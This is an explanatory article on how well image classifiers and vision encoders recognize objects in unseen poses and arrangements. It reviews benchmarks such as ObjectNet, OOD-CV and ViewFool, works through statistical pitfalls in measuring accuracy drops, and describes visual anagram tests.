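# Robustness of machine vision to unseen object poses and arrangements

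## Poses, arrangements and what a vision model has not seen

Object recognition is the part of computer vision in which a program names the things an image shows. Most of these programs today are neural networks trained on large collections of photographs, and they do well on new photographs of the same sort. They do worse when a familiar object is tipped over, taken apart or in an odd place. Robustness to unseen poses and arrangements is the extent to which recognition remains accurate despite such changes.

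Inception-v3, an image classifier from Google, correctly labels a fire truck that stands upright. When a 3D model of the same truck is turned on its side and rendered as an image, the classifier is liable to mislabel it, sometimes with high confidence, as Alcorn, Li and colleagues found in *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018). The truck's paint, ladder and wheels have not changed. Inception-v3 is an old network, but its workings are simple enough to show where the errors come from.

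### From pixels to a label or an answer

To a network, an image is a grid of numbers, usually three colour values per pixel. A vision encoder, which is a stack of layers of learned arithmetic, turns the grid into a much shorter list of numbers called features. In a classifier, a last layer computes from the features one score z for each possible label, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

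p(label k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Inception-v3 assigns a probability to each of 1,000 labels, and the label with the highest probability is its answer. The labels come from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. Training adjusts the network's weights step by step so that the correct label gets a higher probability on the training photographs.

Because the probabilities must add up to one, such a classifier assigns a label even to an image unlike anything in its training set. Training shapes the features only through the photographs in that set. If every fire truck there stands on its wheels, a feature that amounts to "ladder above wheels" lowers the training error as much as one that would also work on an overturned truck.

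A vision-language model, which takes an image together with a question and mostly answers in text, has the same kind of encoder at the front. The encoder typically produces one list of features for each patch of the image. A small network, the connector, converts these lists into the form in which a language model takes in words, and the language model then produces an answer one piece of text at a time. A wrong answer can therefore start in the encoder or further along. He, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Ultimate3D*, retrained the connector and language model of LLaVA-1.6-13B, an open model, and left its encoder frozen. Accuracy at saying which of eight ways an object faced rose from 16.1% to 72.4%, where guessing would give 12.5%. Much of the information must have been in the encoder's features all along, and the later stages had not been using it. (Saying which way a truck faces is a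 different task from saying that it is a truck, and a model can manage either one without the other.)

Problems in the encoder affect everything built on it. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) used videos of real objects and renderings of household products at every 5 degrees around the object. It found that features that are unstable under a change of viewpoint have significant consequences in several applications.

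### Describing a pose

An object's pose is its 3D orientation relative to the camera, which three angles can describe. *ImageNet3D* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), a dataset with pose labels for more than 86,000 photographed objects, uses azimuth, elevation and in-plane rotation. Azimuth changes as the camera moves around a fire truck from the front to the side. Elevation changes as the camera rises from street level to a helicopter. In-plane rotation changes as the camera rotates about its line of sight. Many papers add three numbers for the object's position and call the combination a "6D pose", but here pose means orientation alone.

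Each set of three angles corresponds to a rotation matrix R, and two poses R₁ and R₂ lie a single angle Δ apart, the smallest turn that takes one to the other:

cos Δ = (trace(R₁ᵀR₂) − 1) / 2

Ma and colleagues use this angle to score a model's estimate of a pose. It also measures how far a test pose is from the nearest pose in the training images.

In-plane rotation, about the camera's line of sight, turns the object's image without revealing any new surface, as when a photograph of the truck hangs crooked. Out-of-plane rotation, about any other axis, hides some surfaces and reveals others, as when the truck turns to show its rear doors. If the truck rolls onto its side, a camera facing its grille records an in-plane rotation, while a camera facing its flank records an out-of-plane one, with the roof or underside replacing the flank in view. *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization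 to Objects in Novel Orientations* (2021) reports that networks' recognition generalized to new orientations that look like in-plane rotations of familiar ones, but not to other new orientations.

An in-plane rotation can turn the whole picture or only an object in it. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) used images of both kinds, with objects such as a koala or a vase turned against a fixed background in the second. Turning only the object changes its relation to its surroundings as well as its pose. Tests also differ in which angles they vary. The benchmark by He and colleagues keeps every rendered object upright and the camera level, so it never includes, for example, an overturned truck.

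An object's canonical pose is the orientation in which people usually photograph it, such as a chair standing upright, seen from the front or side. Dataset builders use the term differently, to mean the reference orientation from which they measure angles, which need not be the most common view. Ma and colleagues, for instance, set this reference by lining up wheels, handles and spouts across 200 categories.

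When the task is to name the truck, pose is a nuisance factor, a property of the image that should not affect the label. Lighting is another. *OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a test set for ten object categories, covers six nuisance factors separately: pose, shape, texture, context, weather and partial occlusion. Whether a factor is a nuisance depends on the task. For example, a robot that must grip the truck's door handle needs to know the truck's pose.

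These two needs correspond to two properties of a representation, invariance and equivariance. Let x be the image, T a transformation of it and f the encoder. The representation is invariant if f(Tx) = f(x), so rotating the image by 30 degrees leaves the features unchanged. It is equivariant if f(Tx) = T′f(x), where T′ is a known change that corresponds to T. For example, if an arrow marking the truck's front is computed from the image, rotating the image by 30 degrees rotates the arrow by 30 degrees too. Perfect invariance to pose would make it easy to name an object but impossible to grip it using the features, because they would no longer contain the pose. Ma and colleagues test whether features contain the pose by freezing an encoder and training three linear classifiers to recover the three angles from its features.

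### What photographers leave out

An object's canonical pose depends on people as much as on the object. Mezuman and Weiss, in *Learning about Canonical Views from Internet Image Collections*, list four ways psychologists have identified this view: as the one people rate best, the one they first imagine, the one they would choose for a photograph, or the one from which they name the object fastest and with the fewest errors. Palmer, Rosch and Chase suggested that all four lead to the same view. Their subjects rated views of a horse best when they were slightly off side-on and worst when they were from above. In *What object attributes determine canonical views?*, participants turned virtual objects to the angle they would use for a photograph in a brochure, and their choices were largely consistent with one another.

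Mezuman and Weiss then checked whether the views people prefer are also the most common in pictures on the web. They searched Google Images for the twelve categories from the older experiments and sorted the results by view. In eleven of the twelve, the most common view was the one people had rated best, or its mirror image. For the horse, the most common view was the one rated second. They also found preferred views in ImageNet. The people who cleaned up that collection had no instructions about views, so the bias was already in the photographs.

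Image datasets of vehicles cover some viewing angles more than others. In three datasets of cars and aircraft, *Improving Annotation for 3D Pose Dataset of Fine-Grained Object Categories* (2018) found azimuths all around the circle but elevation and in-plane rotation concentrated near zero, because people photograph cars and aircraft from the ground with a level camera. *How useful is photo-realistic rendering for visual learning?* (2016) found that two collections of car images oversampled certain azimuths. Vehicles in one traffic dataset appear mostly from the front or the rear, according to *Attribute Descent* (2022), because the cameras are fixed and the vehicles keep to their lanes.

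Uncommon views are also hard to collect in quantity from the web, as *OOWL500* (2021) illustrates with the query "dogs from behind". *OOWL500* instead used a drone that flew around objects and took pictures at fixed intervals.

Mezuman and Weiss give reasons to doubt that the views most common in photographs are also the most common in everyday life. People mostly see dogs from above but photograph them from the dog's own height. Drivers see cars from behind, but the favoured photograph of a vehicle is an oblique view. A camera on a car or a robot takes whatever view its position gives it, so views that are rare in training may be common in use.

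All this makes "out-of-distribution", meaning of a kind absent from the training data or very rare in it, a matter of degree. Suppose each training photograph of a fire truck is a point x_i in the space of poses. Put a small bump K on every point and average the bumps:

density(x) = (1/n) Σ_i K(x − x_i)

Mezuman and Weiss use this estimator to find the most common view, but it can find rare views equally well. For fire trucks, the density would be high for the oblique front view, low for views from above the roof and close to zero for views from under the chassis. There would be no sharp boundary between seen and unseen poses, so the tester has to choose one. Zhao and colleagues note that data is out-of-distribution only relative to some training set. They divided an existing collection so that training and test poses did not overlap, and three annotators then removed training images that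 looked too much like the test images. Nobody can do the same for a model trained on a large share of the public web, and whether anything is truly unseen by such a model is itself a hard question.

A test set made of ordinary photographs has the same bias towards usual viewpoints, so it can favour models whose guesses lean towards them. The viewpoints in ImageNet3D "concentrate sharply along the equator", as *Every9D-22M* (2026) puts it, and models trained on a broader range of viewpoints estimated poses considerably worse on that dataset.

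### A new pose, a new arrangement, a new setting

An overturned fire truck is a known object in a new pose. Its parts keep their positions relative to one another, and only the truck's orientation to the camera has changed, so a model that even partly represents the truck's 3D shape could in principle recognize it.

An upright fire truck with its ladder fixed under the chassis and its wheels on the roof has known parts in a new arrangement. Arrangement means how an object's parts, or the objects in a scene, are placed relative to one another. Every part may be in plain view at a familiar angle. A model that only counts parts would still label the object a fire truck, but the correct label is debatable because, unlike an overturned truck, a heap of truck parts may not be a truck.

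An intact, upright fire truck in a swimming pool is a known object in a new setting. If the image differs from a familiar photograph only outside the truck's outline, a failure suggests that the model depends on the background. Classifiers can sometimes name an object from the background after the object has been removed, which is why Alcorn and colleagues rendered their objects against plain grey.

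Real photographs mix the three. An overturned truck usually lies in a ditch, with its ladder bent and a crane beside it, so a wrong label for that picture would be weak evidence of a problem with pose. Zhao and colleagues checked their web images by hand and discarded those in which several nuisance factors had changed at once. Jointed bodies can't be sorted this way, because their pose and arrangement change together. A person looking over one shoulder has a torso facing one way and a head facing another, and He and colleagues found such conflicts in some of the photographs of people whose orientation their retrained models got wrong.

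### Why a turned object is unlike a blurred one

A good deal of work on robustness has used noise, blur and compression, partly because a short program can apply them to any photograph. Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, and noise adds a small random amount to each. In moderate amounts, both leave a truck's outline, the order of its parts and its visible surfaces in place. Turning the truck out of the image plane changes its outline, makes some parts look shorter, hides others and exposes surfaces that the first picture did not contain. No filter can compute the underside of a truck from a photograph of its side, so the tester needs a 3D model or another photograph.

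Hidden surfaces matter most when only a few surfaces identify the object. *MOO* (2026), a dataset for telling individual cows apart, is an extreme case. Models trained on side views scored a mean average precision (a retrieval measure with a maximum of 1) of at least 0.98 on side views and at most 0.17 on front and rear views. The head, chest and hindquarters have fewer markings than the flanks, and two near-frontal pictures of one cow may show opposite flanks and so share little visible surface. Recognising a cow as a cow is much easier than telling one cow from another, so drops this large are unlikely when a model only has to recognise a fire truck. Balls are at the other extreme because they look much the same from every angle. Alcorn and colleagues found Inception-v3 far more accurate across poses for ball-like objects than for traffic objects.

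Techniques that help vision models handle synthetic noise and altered textures do not reliably help with other changes either. Zhao and colleagues tested two of these techniques, repainting training images in other styles and blending them with heavily altered copies, and found that neither helped with new shapes or poses.

### What a tester has to find out

Anyone testing a model on unusual views has to specify which poses or arrangements were missing from which training images before asking how much accuracy drops. The drop is accuracy on familiar poses or arrangements minus accuracy on unfamiliar ones, so a model that goes from 85% to 60% has a drop of 25 percentage points.

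The next step is to find the cause of the failures, which the number does not show. Alcorn and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. The training photographs may omit uncommon poses, or the network may fail when an object turns slightly, even from a pose it has learned. Both could be true. The right repair depends on the cause, since a wider range of photographs would directly address the first problem but perhaps only part of the second. The last step is to test whether the repair works on objects, poses and cameras that were not used to develop it.

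## Building a test of unseen poses

To measure an accuracy drop, a tester needs pictures of the same kinds of object in familiar and unfamiliar poses, with a record of the pose in each. The pictures can come from a camera or from a renderer, which is a program that computes an image from a 3D model.

### Renders or photographs

A renderer takes a mesh of triangles for the object's surface, image files that colour it, lights, a background and a camera. The tester can rotate the mesh and leave everything else alone, so if the network's answer changes, the rotation caused it. A renderer can also produce poses that would be hard to photograph, such as a fire truck balanced on its nose. But renders don't look quite like photographs, and a network trained on photographs may fail for that reason alone. Convincing 3D models are also scarce. Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 and kept the best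 30.

Photographs look realistic, but someone has to put each object into position. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) had workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, photograph objects in their own homes. Each task specified a type of object, one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. The worker's phone showed a box with labelled faces turning from the object's ordinary pose into the requested one, then laid the box over the camera image as a guide. Workers matched the requested rotation to within about 20 degrees. They took 95,824 pictures, of which the team kept 50,000. Many of the rejected pictures were photographs of screens, taken by workers who didn't have the object.

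ObjectNet has 313 classes, of which 113 are also in ImageNet. Six networks published between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet's pictures of those 113 classes than on ImageNet's. ObjectNet comes with no training set, and its licence forbids training on its pictures. Each picture has a red border one pixel wide, so anyone can check whether a training set includes it.

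The drop of 40 to 45 points combines the effects of rotation, camera angle, room and any other differences between photographs taken in workers' homes and those on the web. To separate these effects, Barbu and colleagues sorted the conditions within each class by ResNet-152's accuracy. They then averaged the sorted accuracies across classes and compared the best with the worst. The gap was about 20 points for rotation and 15 each for room and camera angle.

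However, sorting by accuracy produces a gap even when the factor being tested has no effect. Suppose a network's accuracy is 29% in every room, the same as ResNet-152's overall accuracy on the shared classes. With about 40 pictures per class in each room, chance alone would put the best of the four rooms nearly 15 points above the worst. Accuracy varied considerably between classes, which lowers that figure by a few points, but most of the reported gap for rooms could still be noise. The breakdown is therefore weak evidence of how much each factor matters.

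Another test in the same paper avoids this problem, and it shows that a few examples of ObjectNet's style don't remove what makes the dataset hard. Barbu and colleagues made one exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on its pictures. Eight pictures per class raised accuracy on the shared classes from 29% to 39%, and 64 per class raised it to 50%. On eleven other datasets, eight pictures per class had typically added about 37 points.

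Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, disputed the size of the original drop. ImageNet photographs mostly show one object close up, while ObjectNet pictures often contain several, so a network might be marked wrong for naming another object in the picture. Borji drew boxes around the target objects in all 18,574 pictures of the shared classes and tested networks on the boxes alone. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than the published figures. It was 20 to 30 points higher than in his own run on whole pictures, but that run had started from a lower accuracy than the published one, possibly because he did not use altered copies of the test pictures. Some classes changed far more than others, with accuracy on bananas, for example, rising from 27% to 70%.

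If the smaller gain is correct, about 25 to 35 points of the drop remain after cropping. Borji himself concluded that even adding 25 points to the best published result would not close the gap. The remaining drop still combines the effects of rotation, camera angle and unfamiliar makes of object, and it was measured on networks that are now old.

OOD-CV-v2, the test set that covers six nuisance factors separately, grew out of a smaller test set that avoids both problems. In *OOD-CV*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) cropped each picture to the object before classifying it and let only one factor differ from the training pictures. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on 8,532 pictures of ten categories. It scored 85.2% on familiar conditions and 73.8% on new poses, a drop of 11.4 points. New weather caused the largest drop, 16 points, and new backgrounds the smallest,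 6.5 points.

The order of the factors changed when Zhao and colleagues enlarged the collection for OOD-CV-v2. The drop for new poses shrank to 7.8 points, the smallest of all six factors, and the drop for new backgrounds grew to 18.8, second only to occlusion. The network design and the ten categories were the same in both versions, so the difference probably comes from which pictures the team found. A ranking of nuisance factors from one set of web images can change with another set, even for the same network design.

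Pretraining may also have exposed the network to the "unseen" poses before the experiment began, because some of the photographs that the team divided by pose came from ImageNet.

Repainting and blending the training images didn't help with new poses in either version of OOD-CV. In the first version, repainting lowered accuracy on new poses from 73.8% to 72.6%, and blending, by a method called AugMix, lowered it to 73.3%. Adversarial training, which uses images with small worst-case changes to their pixels, lowered it to 71.6%. AugMix did raise accuracy in new weather by 6 points. In OOD-CV-v2, none of the methods changed accuracy on new poses by more than half a point. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this is because the methods change an object's appearance but not its geometry.

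### The average pose and the worst pose

A tester can measure accuracy over a whole range of poses or search for poses in which the network fails. Measuring accuracy estimates how often the network will be wrong in use, provided the test poses resemble the poses that occur there. Searching for failures shows whether dangerous views exist, but the result depends on how thorough the search is, since a longer search may find more failures.

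*Objaverse* (2022), which introduced a large collection of 3D objects, rendered each object from 12 random orientations and classified the renders with several versions of CLIP. CLIP is an encoder trained on images and their captions, and it can classify an image by choosing the label whose text features are closest to the image's features. The paper compared the share of renders that a model classified correctly with the share of objects that it classified correctly at least once in 12 tries. It found a large gap and concluded that the models were overfitted to standard views. But chance alone can produce a large gap. A model that was right on 30% of renders, with its errors scattered at random, would be right at least once for almost 99% of objects. Only the part of the gap that exceeds this effect of chance could be evidence about pose.

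Alcorn and colleagues searched for failures directly. One version of their search works as follows.

1. Choose an object and a wrong label, such as "fire truck" for a school bus.
2. Render the object in ten random poses at each of 30 distances from the camera. Keep the pose to which the classifier gives the highest probability of the wrong label.
3. Move one of the six numbers that fix the object's rotation and position slightly up and slightly down. Render both versions and record how the classifier's loss changes.
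4. Do the same for the other numbers, which gives an approximate slope in every direction.
5. Take a small step down the slope, and repeat 100 times from step 3.

The loss L is the negative logarithm of the wrong label's probability, so it falls as the classifier grows more confident in its mistake. For each number w_i, with h = 0.001 and step size γ = 0.001, the calculation is

∂L/∂w_i ≈ [L(w_i + h/2) − L(w_i − h/2)] / h

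w_i ← w_i − γ ∂L/∂w_i

In practice the search represents each angle by its cosine and sine, so that 359 degrees and 1 degree count as neighbours. It needs these small trial moves because an ordinary renderer does not compute the slope. Alcorn and colleagues also tried a renderer that does, but its images were lower quality.

The paper's best-known number, that networks misclassify 97% of the pose space, comes from drawing poses at random, without using the slope. For the median of 30 objects from traffic scenes, Inception-v3 classified 3.09% of the renders correctly. "Pose" there includes position, and the correct answers came mostly when the object was close to the camera, so some of the 97% reflects the difficulty of recognising objects that appear small. Other results depend less on distance. Starting from a pose that the network had classified correctly, a rotation of about 10 degrees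 in yaw, 8 in pitch or 9 in roll could cause an error.

Alcorn and colleagues also showed other networks renders of the poses that fooled Inception-v3. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 99.4%. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different dataset, misclassified 75.5%. A network that fails on 97% of all poses would fail on about 97% of any random selection. If AlexNet and ResNet-50 are about as fragile as Inception-v3, only the two or three points above 97% are evidence of a shared weakness.

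A purchased 3D model may not match any real object, which limits what such a search can show about the physical world. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) replaced the model with a neural radiance field (NeRF), a small network trained on pictures of a single object from many known camera positions. The network takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. A program computes each pixel's colour by adding up the colours along the line of sight from the camera, giving more weight to dense, unobstructed points. After training, the NeRF can produce views that no camera recorded.

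ViewFool then looks for a whole region of bad viewpoints, because nobody can place a real camera at exactly one. It describes the region by a probability distribution p over six numbers for the camera's rotation and position, and maximises

E[L(f(R(v)), y)] + λ H(p)

Here R(v) is the image rendered from viewpoint v, f is the classifier, y is the correct label and L is the classifier's loss on it. H is the entropy of p, which increases as the viewpoints spread out, and λ sets how much the spread counts. In each round the program draws 50 viewpoints, renders them, and adjusts the centre and width of p to favour those with high loss. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on a model whose weights are secret.

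Dong and colleagues tested ViewFool on NeRFs of 100 3D models. ResNet-50 misclassified about 19% of ordinary views, 54% of views from random camera positions and rotations, and 89% of views from ViewFool's final distribution. The network and the objects were the same throughout, so ResNet-50 could look tolerable or hopeless depending on which figure is quoted.

The entropy term made the viewpoints found with the NeRF more likely to cause errors when an image of the object itself replaced the NeRF's version. For ViT-B/16, another classifier, the worst viewpoint still caused errors on 77% of objects without the term and 88% with it.

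ViewFool's distribution has a single peak, but *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) points out that an object can have several separate regions of viewpoints that cause errors. The same paper found ViewFool's search too slow to repeat during training. Dong and colleagues used the viewpoints they found with ViewFool to build ImageNet-V, a fixed test on which 40 classifiers all did significantly worse. Because the search selected viewpoints that cause errors, accuracy on ImageNet-V doesn't estimate accuracy in real-world use.

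### Ruling out other causes

If a network fails on renders of overturned trucks, the cause may be the pose or the rendering. The tester can find out which by rendering the same objects in familiar poses. Alcorn and colleagues rendered their 30 objects upright, from 12 directions at each of three distances, and Inception-v3 labelled 83% of these renders correctly, compared with 77% of ImageNet photographs. A high score was expected because they had used the same check to choose the objects, but it rules out rendering as the main cause of the later failures.

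Symmetric objects cause the opposite problem. A plain bottle looks the same after any turn about its long axis, so pictures of it in "new" poses may show nothing new, which makes the drop look smaller. A tester can leave such objects out or count only the rotations that change the picture. For each ObjectNet class, Barbu and colleagues marked two axes, or one if the object was symmetric about it, or none if the object was a sphere.

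In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) built these controls into a test of 38 networks. They used 3D models of 17 objects, from an airliner to a wheelbarrow, most of which look clearly different from different sides (the table lamp is a doubtful case). They chose only objects that a ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when nearly upright. They turned each object about one axis at a time (yaw, pitch or roll) and rendered it against two ordinary backgrounds and a plain grey one. They treated poses within 10 degrees of upright as familiar and those from 11 to 349 degrees as unfamiliar. The networks included convolutional networks and transformers, the two main designs for vision, and their training sets ranged from about one million to 3.6 billion images.

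All 38 networks did worse on the unfamiliar poses. The average drop was 29.5 points and the largest was 45.5. An EfficientNet-L2 trained on 300 million images by a method called Noisy Student dropped least, by 14.5 points. Networks with more training data generally lost less, whatever their design. Network size mattered too, since a smaller EfficientNet trained by the same method on the same images did about as well as networks with far less data. But data and size can't be the whole explanation, because the SWAG networks had 3.6 billion training images and more parameters and didn't beat the EfficientNet-L2. Abbas and Deny suggest that the training method made a difference, because Noisy Student rotates and shears its training images, while SWAG only crops and flips them. They did not test this by training one network both ways.

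Out-of-plane rotations were slightly harder than in-plane ones for most networks, and hardest at 90 degrees. Abbas and Deny also compared turning the object alone with turning the entire picture. Weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright, and they lost accuracy when only the background turned. The best networks did better when everything turned together, and they improved on the main test when grey replaced the ordinary backgrounds. Abbas and Deny suggest that an upright background helps weaker networks, while a mismatch, such as an overturned truck on an upright street, misleads stronger ones. The ranking of networks could therefore depend on which kind of background a test uses.

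Objects in use are often turned and far away at once, so Abbas and Deny combined the changes, on grey backgrounds. Turning an object about all three axes cost another 6 to 16.5 points compared with one axis. When they changed its size as well, accuracy was 24.5 to 78.2 points below that for upright objects of normal size, and the best network was right 75% of the time. For most networks, a simple rule predicted the result:

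P(correct when turned and resized) ≈ P(correct when turned) × P(correct when resized)

We would expect this if the two changes caused errors independently. This assumption fits OOD-CV less consistently. For a new pose with a new background, it predicts 58% in the first version, where ResNet-50 scored 60.7%, and about 50% in the second, where ResNet-50 scored 43.5%. Whether or not the errors are independent, a network that performs fairly well with each change alone can perform badly with both together.

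To check their result on real objects, Abbas and Deny took about 10,000 frames from CO3D, a collection of videos in which people walk around household and street objects. On average, the networks scored 5.2 points lower on these frames than on ordinary photographs of the same ten categories from ImageNetV2, a later dataset collected in the same way as ImageNet. Four networks trained on very large datasets lost almost nothing. The average gap would have been 15.6 points if the baseline were ImageNet, but 10.4 of those points are the drop from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, which is unrelated to walking around an object.

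The 5.2 points probably reflect a difference in what the two tests measure, rather than exaggeration of the problem by the renders. A person filming a bench walks around it and doesn't turn it over, so the frames vary mainly in azimuth and contain few of the tipped poses that caused the failures in the renders.

### Drawing rotations evenly

Reporting an average over all poses requires sampling rotations uniformly. Drawing yaw, pitch and roll independently and uniformly from the full circle, as Alcorn and colleagues did, does not achieve this, because these are Euler angles, which describe three successive turns about fixed axes.

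Choosing yaw, pitch and roll uniformly does not produce uniformly distributed rotations, for the same reason that choosing latitude and longitude uniformly puts too many points near the poles of a globe. A circle of latitude at 80 degrees is much shorter than the equator but receives just as many points. Suppose that yaw turns a fire truck about the vertical, pitch tips its nose up or down, and roll turns it about its own length. The direction of the nose then behaves like a point on the globe. With uniform angles, the nose points within 30 degrees of straight up or straight down in a third of the renders, compared with 13% for uniformly distributed rotations.

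An even sample has to give each pitch a weight in proportion to the length of its circle:

dR ∝ cos(pitch) d(yaw) d(pitch) d(roll), with pitch from −90° to 90°

The tester can do this by drawing yaw and roll uniformly and drawing the sine of the pitch, rather than the pitch itself, uniformly between −1 and 1. For existing renders, the tester only needs to weight each result by the absolute value of the cosine of its pitch.

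The correction to the 97% figure is small. Proper weights can raise an object's share of correct answers by a factor of at most π/2, or 1.57, so the median of 3.09% could rise to at most 4.9%. At more moderate accuracies, the bias could be several percentage points. An even sample is right only for claims about all possible orientations. Trucks on a road are nearly always upright, so a test meant to predict errors there should use the poses that occur there.

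### Counting objects as well as images

Test images of the same object are not independent, so even a thousand renders, which take only minutes to produce, may give an imprecise result. If a network has trouble with one forklift, it will probably get many of that forklift's poses wrong, and each further render of it adds little information.

Suppose a test has 50 objects in 20 poses each, 1,000 images in all, and the network is right on 70%. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error treats the images as independent:

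1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1000) = 0.028, or about 3 points

Now let the correlation between results on two images of the same object be ρ = 0.3, and let m be the number of images per object. The design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance, is

1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7

The 1,000 images are worth only 1000 / 6.7 ≈ 149 independent ones, and the margin becomes

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 149) = 0.074, or about 7 points

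The tester should add objects before poses, because more poses would hardly reduce the margin of error. With 100 poses per object, the test would have 5,000 images and still a margin of about 7 points. Using 200 objects in five poses each would keep the test at its original 1,000 images and reduce the margin to about 4 points.

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption for the example, and a real test should estimate it from its own results. If it held for Abbas and Deny's renders, their 17 objects would be worth at most 57 independent images, however many poses they added. The margin on an accuracy of 70% would then be about 12 points. Comparisons within the test are more precise, because every network saw the same 17 objects and each object appeared in both familiar and unfamiliar poses. A simple way to use this is to compute each object's drop in accuracy from familiar to unfamiliar poses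 and base the error bar on how much the drops vary between objects. Even so, with 17 objects, a difference of a few points between two networks might disappear if the test used different objects.

### Tests of newer encoders

ObjectNet, OOD-CV and the search methods all tested classifiers from before 2023. More recent work has mostly examined the features of general-purpose encoders.

*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (Lilova, Bibo and colleagues, 2025) tested seven such encoders on 15 types of object, with views up to 90 degrees apart. The encoders included DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP 2, which learn from images with text. The task was segmentation, which means marking the pixels that belong to each object. A program stores the features of every patch in some reference views, with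 the correct labels. For each patch of a new view, it finds the 30 most similar stored patches and combines their labels. Nothing is trained, so the score depends on whether an object's features remain similar as the camera moves.

The score is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the area they cover together, averaged over classes. In the easy setting, the program has reference views at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees and must segment the views halfway between them. In the extreme setting, it has only the view at 0 degrees.

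| Encoder | Easy | Extreme | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.773 | 0.036 |
| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.728 | 0.035 |
| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.701 | 0.054 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.564 | 0.481 | 0.083 |
| DINO | 0.782 | 0.686 | 0.096 |
| C-RADIOv2 | 0.653 | 0.506 | 0.147 |
| TIPS | 0.667 | 0.462 | 0.205 |

All seven encoders declined most steeply over the first small turns. Only TIPS lost more than a tenth of its starting score in a single 15-degree step, from 15 to 30 degrees. SigLIP 2 scored poorly even in the easy setting, so its low score in the extreme setting is mostly not due to viewpoint.

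These results are encouraging for DINOv2 and DINOv3, but they don't show that either can identify an overturned truck. "Unseen" here means absent from the stored views, and the encoder may have encountered similar views many times in training. Angles are measured from the first frame of each video, so a 90-degree turn can lead from an unusual view to a common one.

Another way to test features is to ask how abruptly they change. *Not all Views are Created Equal* does this for nine encoders, among them CLIP, DINOv2 and the first SigLIP. For a view v, let N(v) be the set of recorded views close to it and d the cosine distance between two lists of features. The instability of the view is the average distance to its neighbours:

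instability(v) = (1/|N(v)|) Σ d(f(v), f(u)), summed over the views u in N(v)

The paper counts a view as unstable if its score is above the 97th percentile for that encoder and dataset. This threshold identifies the least stable views for each encoder, but it can't show that one encoder is more stable than another, because about 3% of views are always above it.

Many of the unstable views are what the paper calls accidental, meaning the camera happens to line up so that the object's shape disappears, as when a painting is seen exactly edge-on. The others, according to the paper, are unstable because they are rare in the training data. For instance, a mattress seen from the front can look like a closed laptop. A clustering program separated the two groups using the features alone, and its "accidental" group matched a human annotator's labels 78% of the time on average. The split is rougher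 for video data such as CO3D, where the supposedly rare views include blurred frames as well as upside-down objects.

On renders of household products, CLIP's top five guesses included the correct label for 69% of stable views, 43% of rare views and 3% of accidental views. On CO3D, its first guess was correct for 79%, 68% and 48%, respectively. A tester who mixes accidental views with rare ones will overstate the effect of missing training poses, because an edge-on painting shows almost nothing recognisable, and training on more photographs of paintings would not change that. It is better to remove accidental views or report them separately.

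The encoders' sets of accidental views also overlapped far more than their sets of rare views. The overlap between two encoders, measured as shared views divided by all views in either set, averaged 0.52 for accidental views and 0.12 for rare ones. A test built from one encoder's unstable rare views would therefore miss most of another's, and comparing the two on it would favour the second encoder.

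## Testing unseen arrangements of parts and objects

To test a new arrangement, a tester has to move an object's parts, or whole objects within a scene, while keeping everything else familiar. This is difficult because a fire truck with rearranged parts may have no correct label, and pasting an object into an unusual room also introduces cut edges around the object.

### Why counting local features can be enough

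A network can do well on ordinary photographs without using the positions of an object's parts. Suppose it computes features h for each of n small regions p_i and averages the evidence they give for each label. The score for label k is

z_k = (1/n) Σ_i w_k · h(p_i)

where w_k is the list of weights for that label. A sum is the same in any order, so moving the ladder under the chassis leaves the score for "fire truck" unchanged, provided that each region stays intact.

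BagNets classify an image from small regions, largely ignoring how those regions are arranged. One version uses regions at most 33 pixels across, in images 224 pixels wide, and still labels 61% of ImageNet photographs correctly, as Doshi, Konkle and colleagues report in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). With regions of 9 pixels, accuracy is 41%, while guessing among 1,000 labels would give 0.1%. High accuracy on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that a network uses the arrangement of parts.

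The obvious test is to cut a photograph into tiles and shuffle them, but this also breaks up the parts themselves and adds sharp edges. If a network then stops classifying the image as a fire truck, the cause could be the new arrangement or just the cuts. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022) set out to avoid this problem in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*.

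### Object anagrams

Doshi and colleagues solved this by making pictures that show a complete object in both arrangements, such as a wolf that rearranges into an elephant. They used a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time, guided by a text prompt.

1. Start with pure noise, divided into a four-by-four grid of squares, and pick a random reordering of the sixteen squares.
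2. Run the model on the image with a prompt for a wolf and record its estimate of the noise.
3. Reorder the squares, run the model on the result with a prompt for an elephant and record that estimate too.
4. Put the second estimate back into the original order and combine it with the first.
5. Remove a little of the combined noise and repeat from step 2 until the picture is clear.

The two finished pictures contain the same sixteen squares, so they have the same colours and nearly the same local texture. A network that only averages local evidence would give them almost identical scores. The scores could still differ slightly because some regions cross the borders between squares.

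The test has 72 such pairs, drawn from nine kinds of animal. The Configural Shape Score (CSS) is the share of pairs in which a network labels both pictures correctly:

CSS = (1/N) Σ_i 1[f(x_i) = y_i and f(x′_i) = y′_i]

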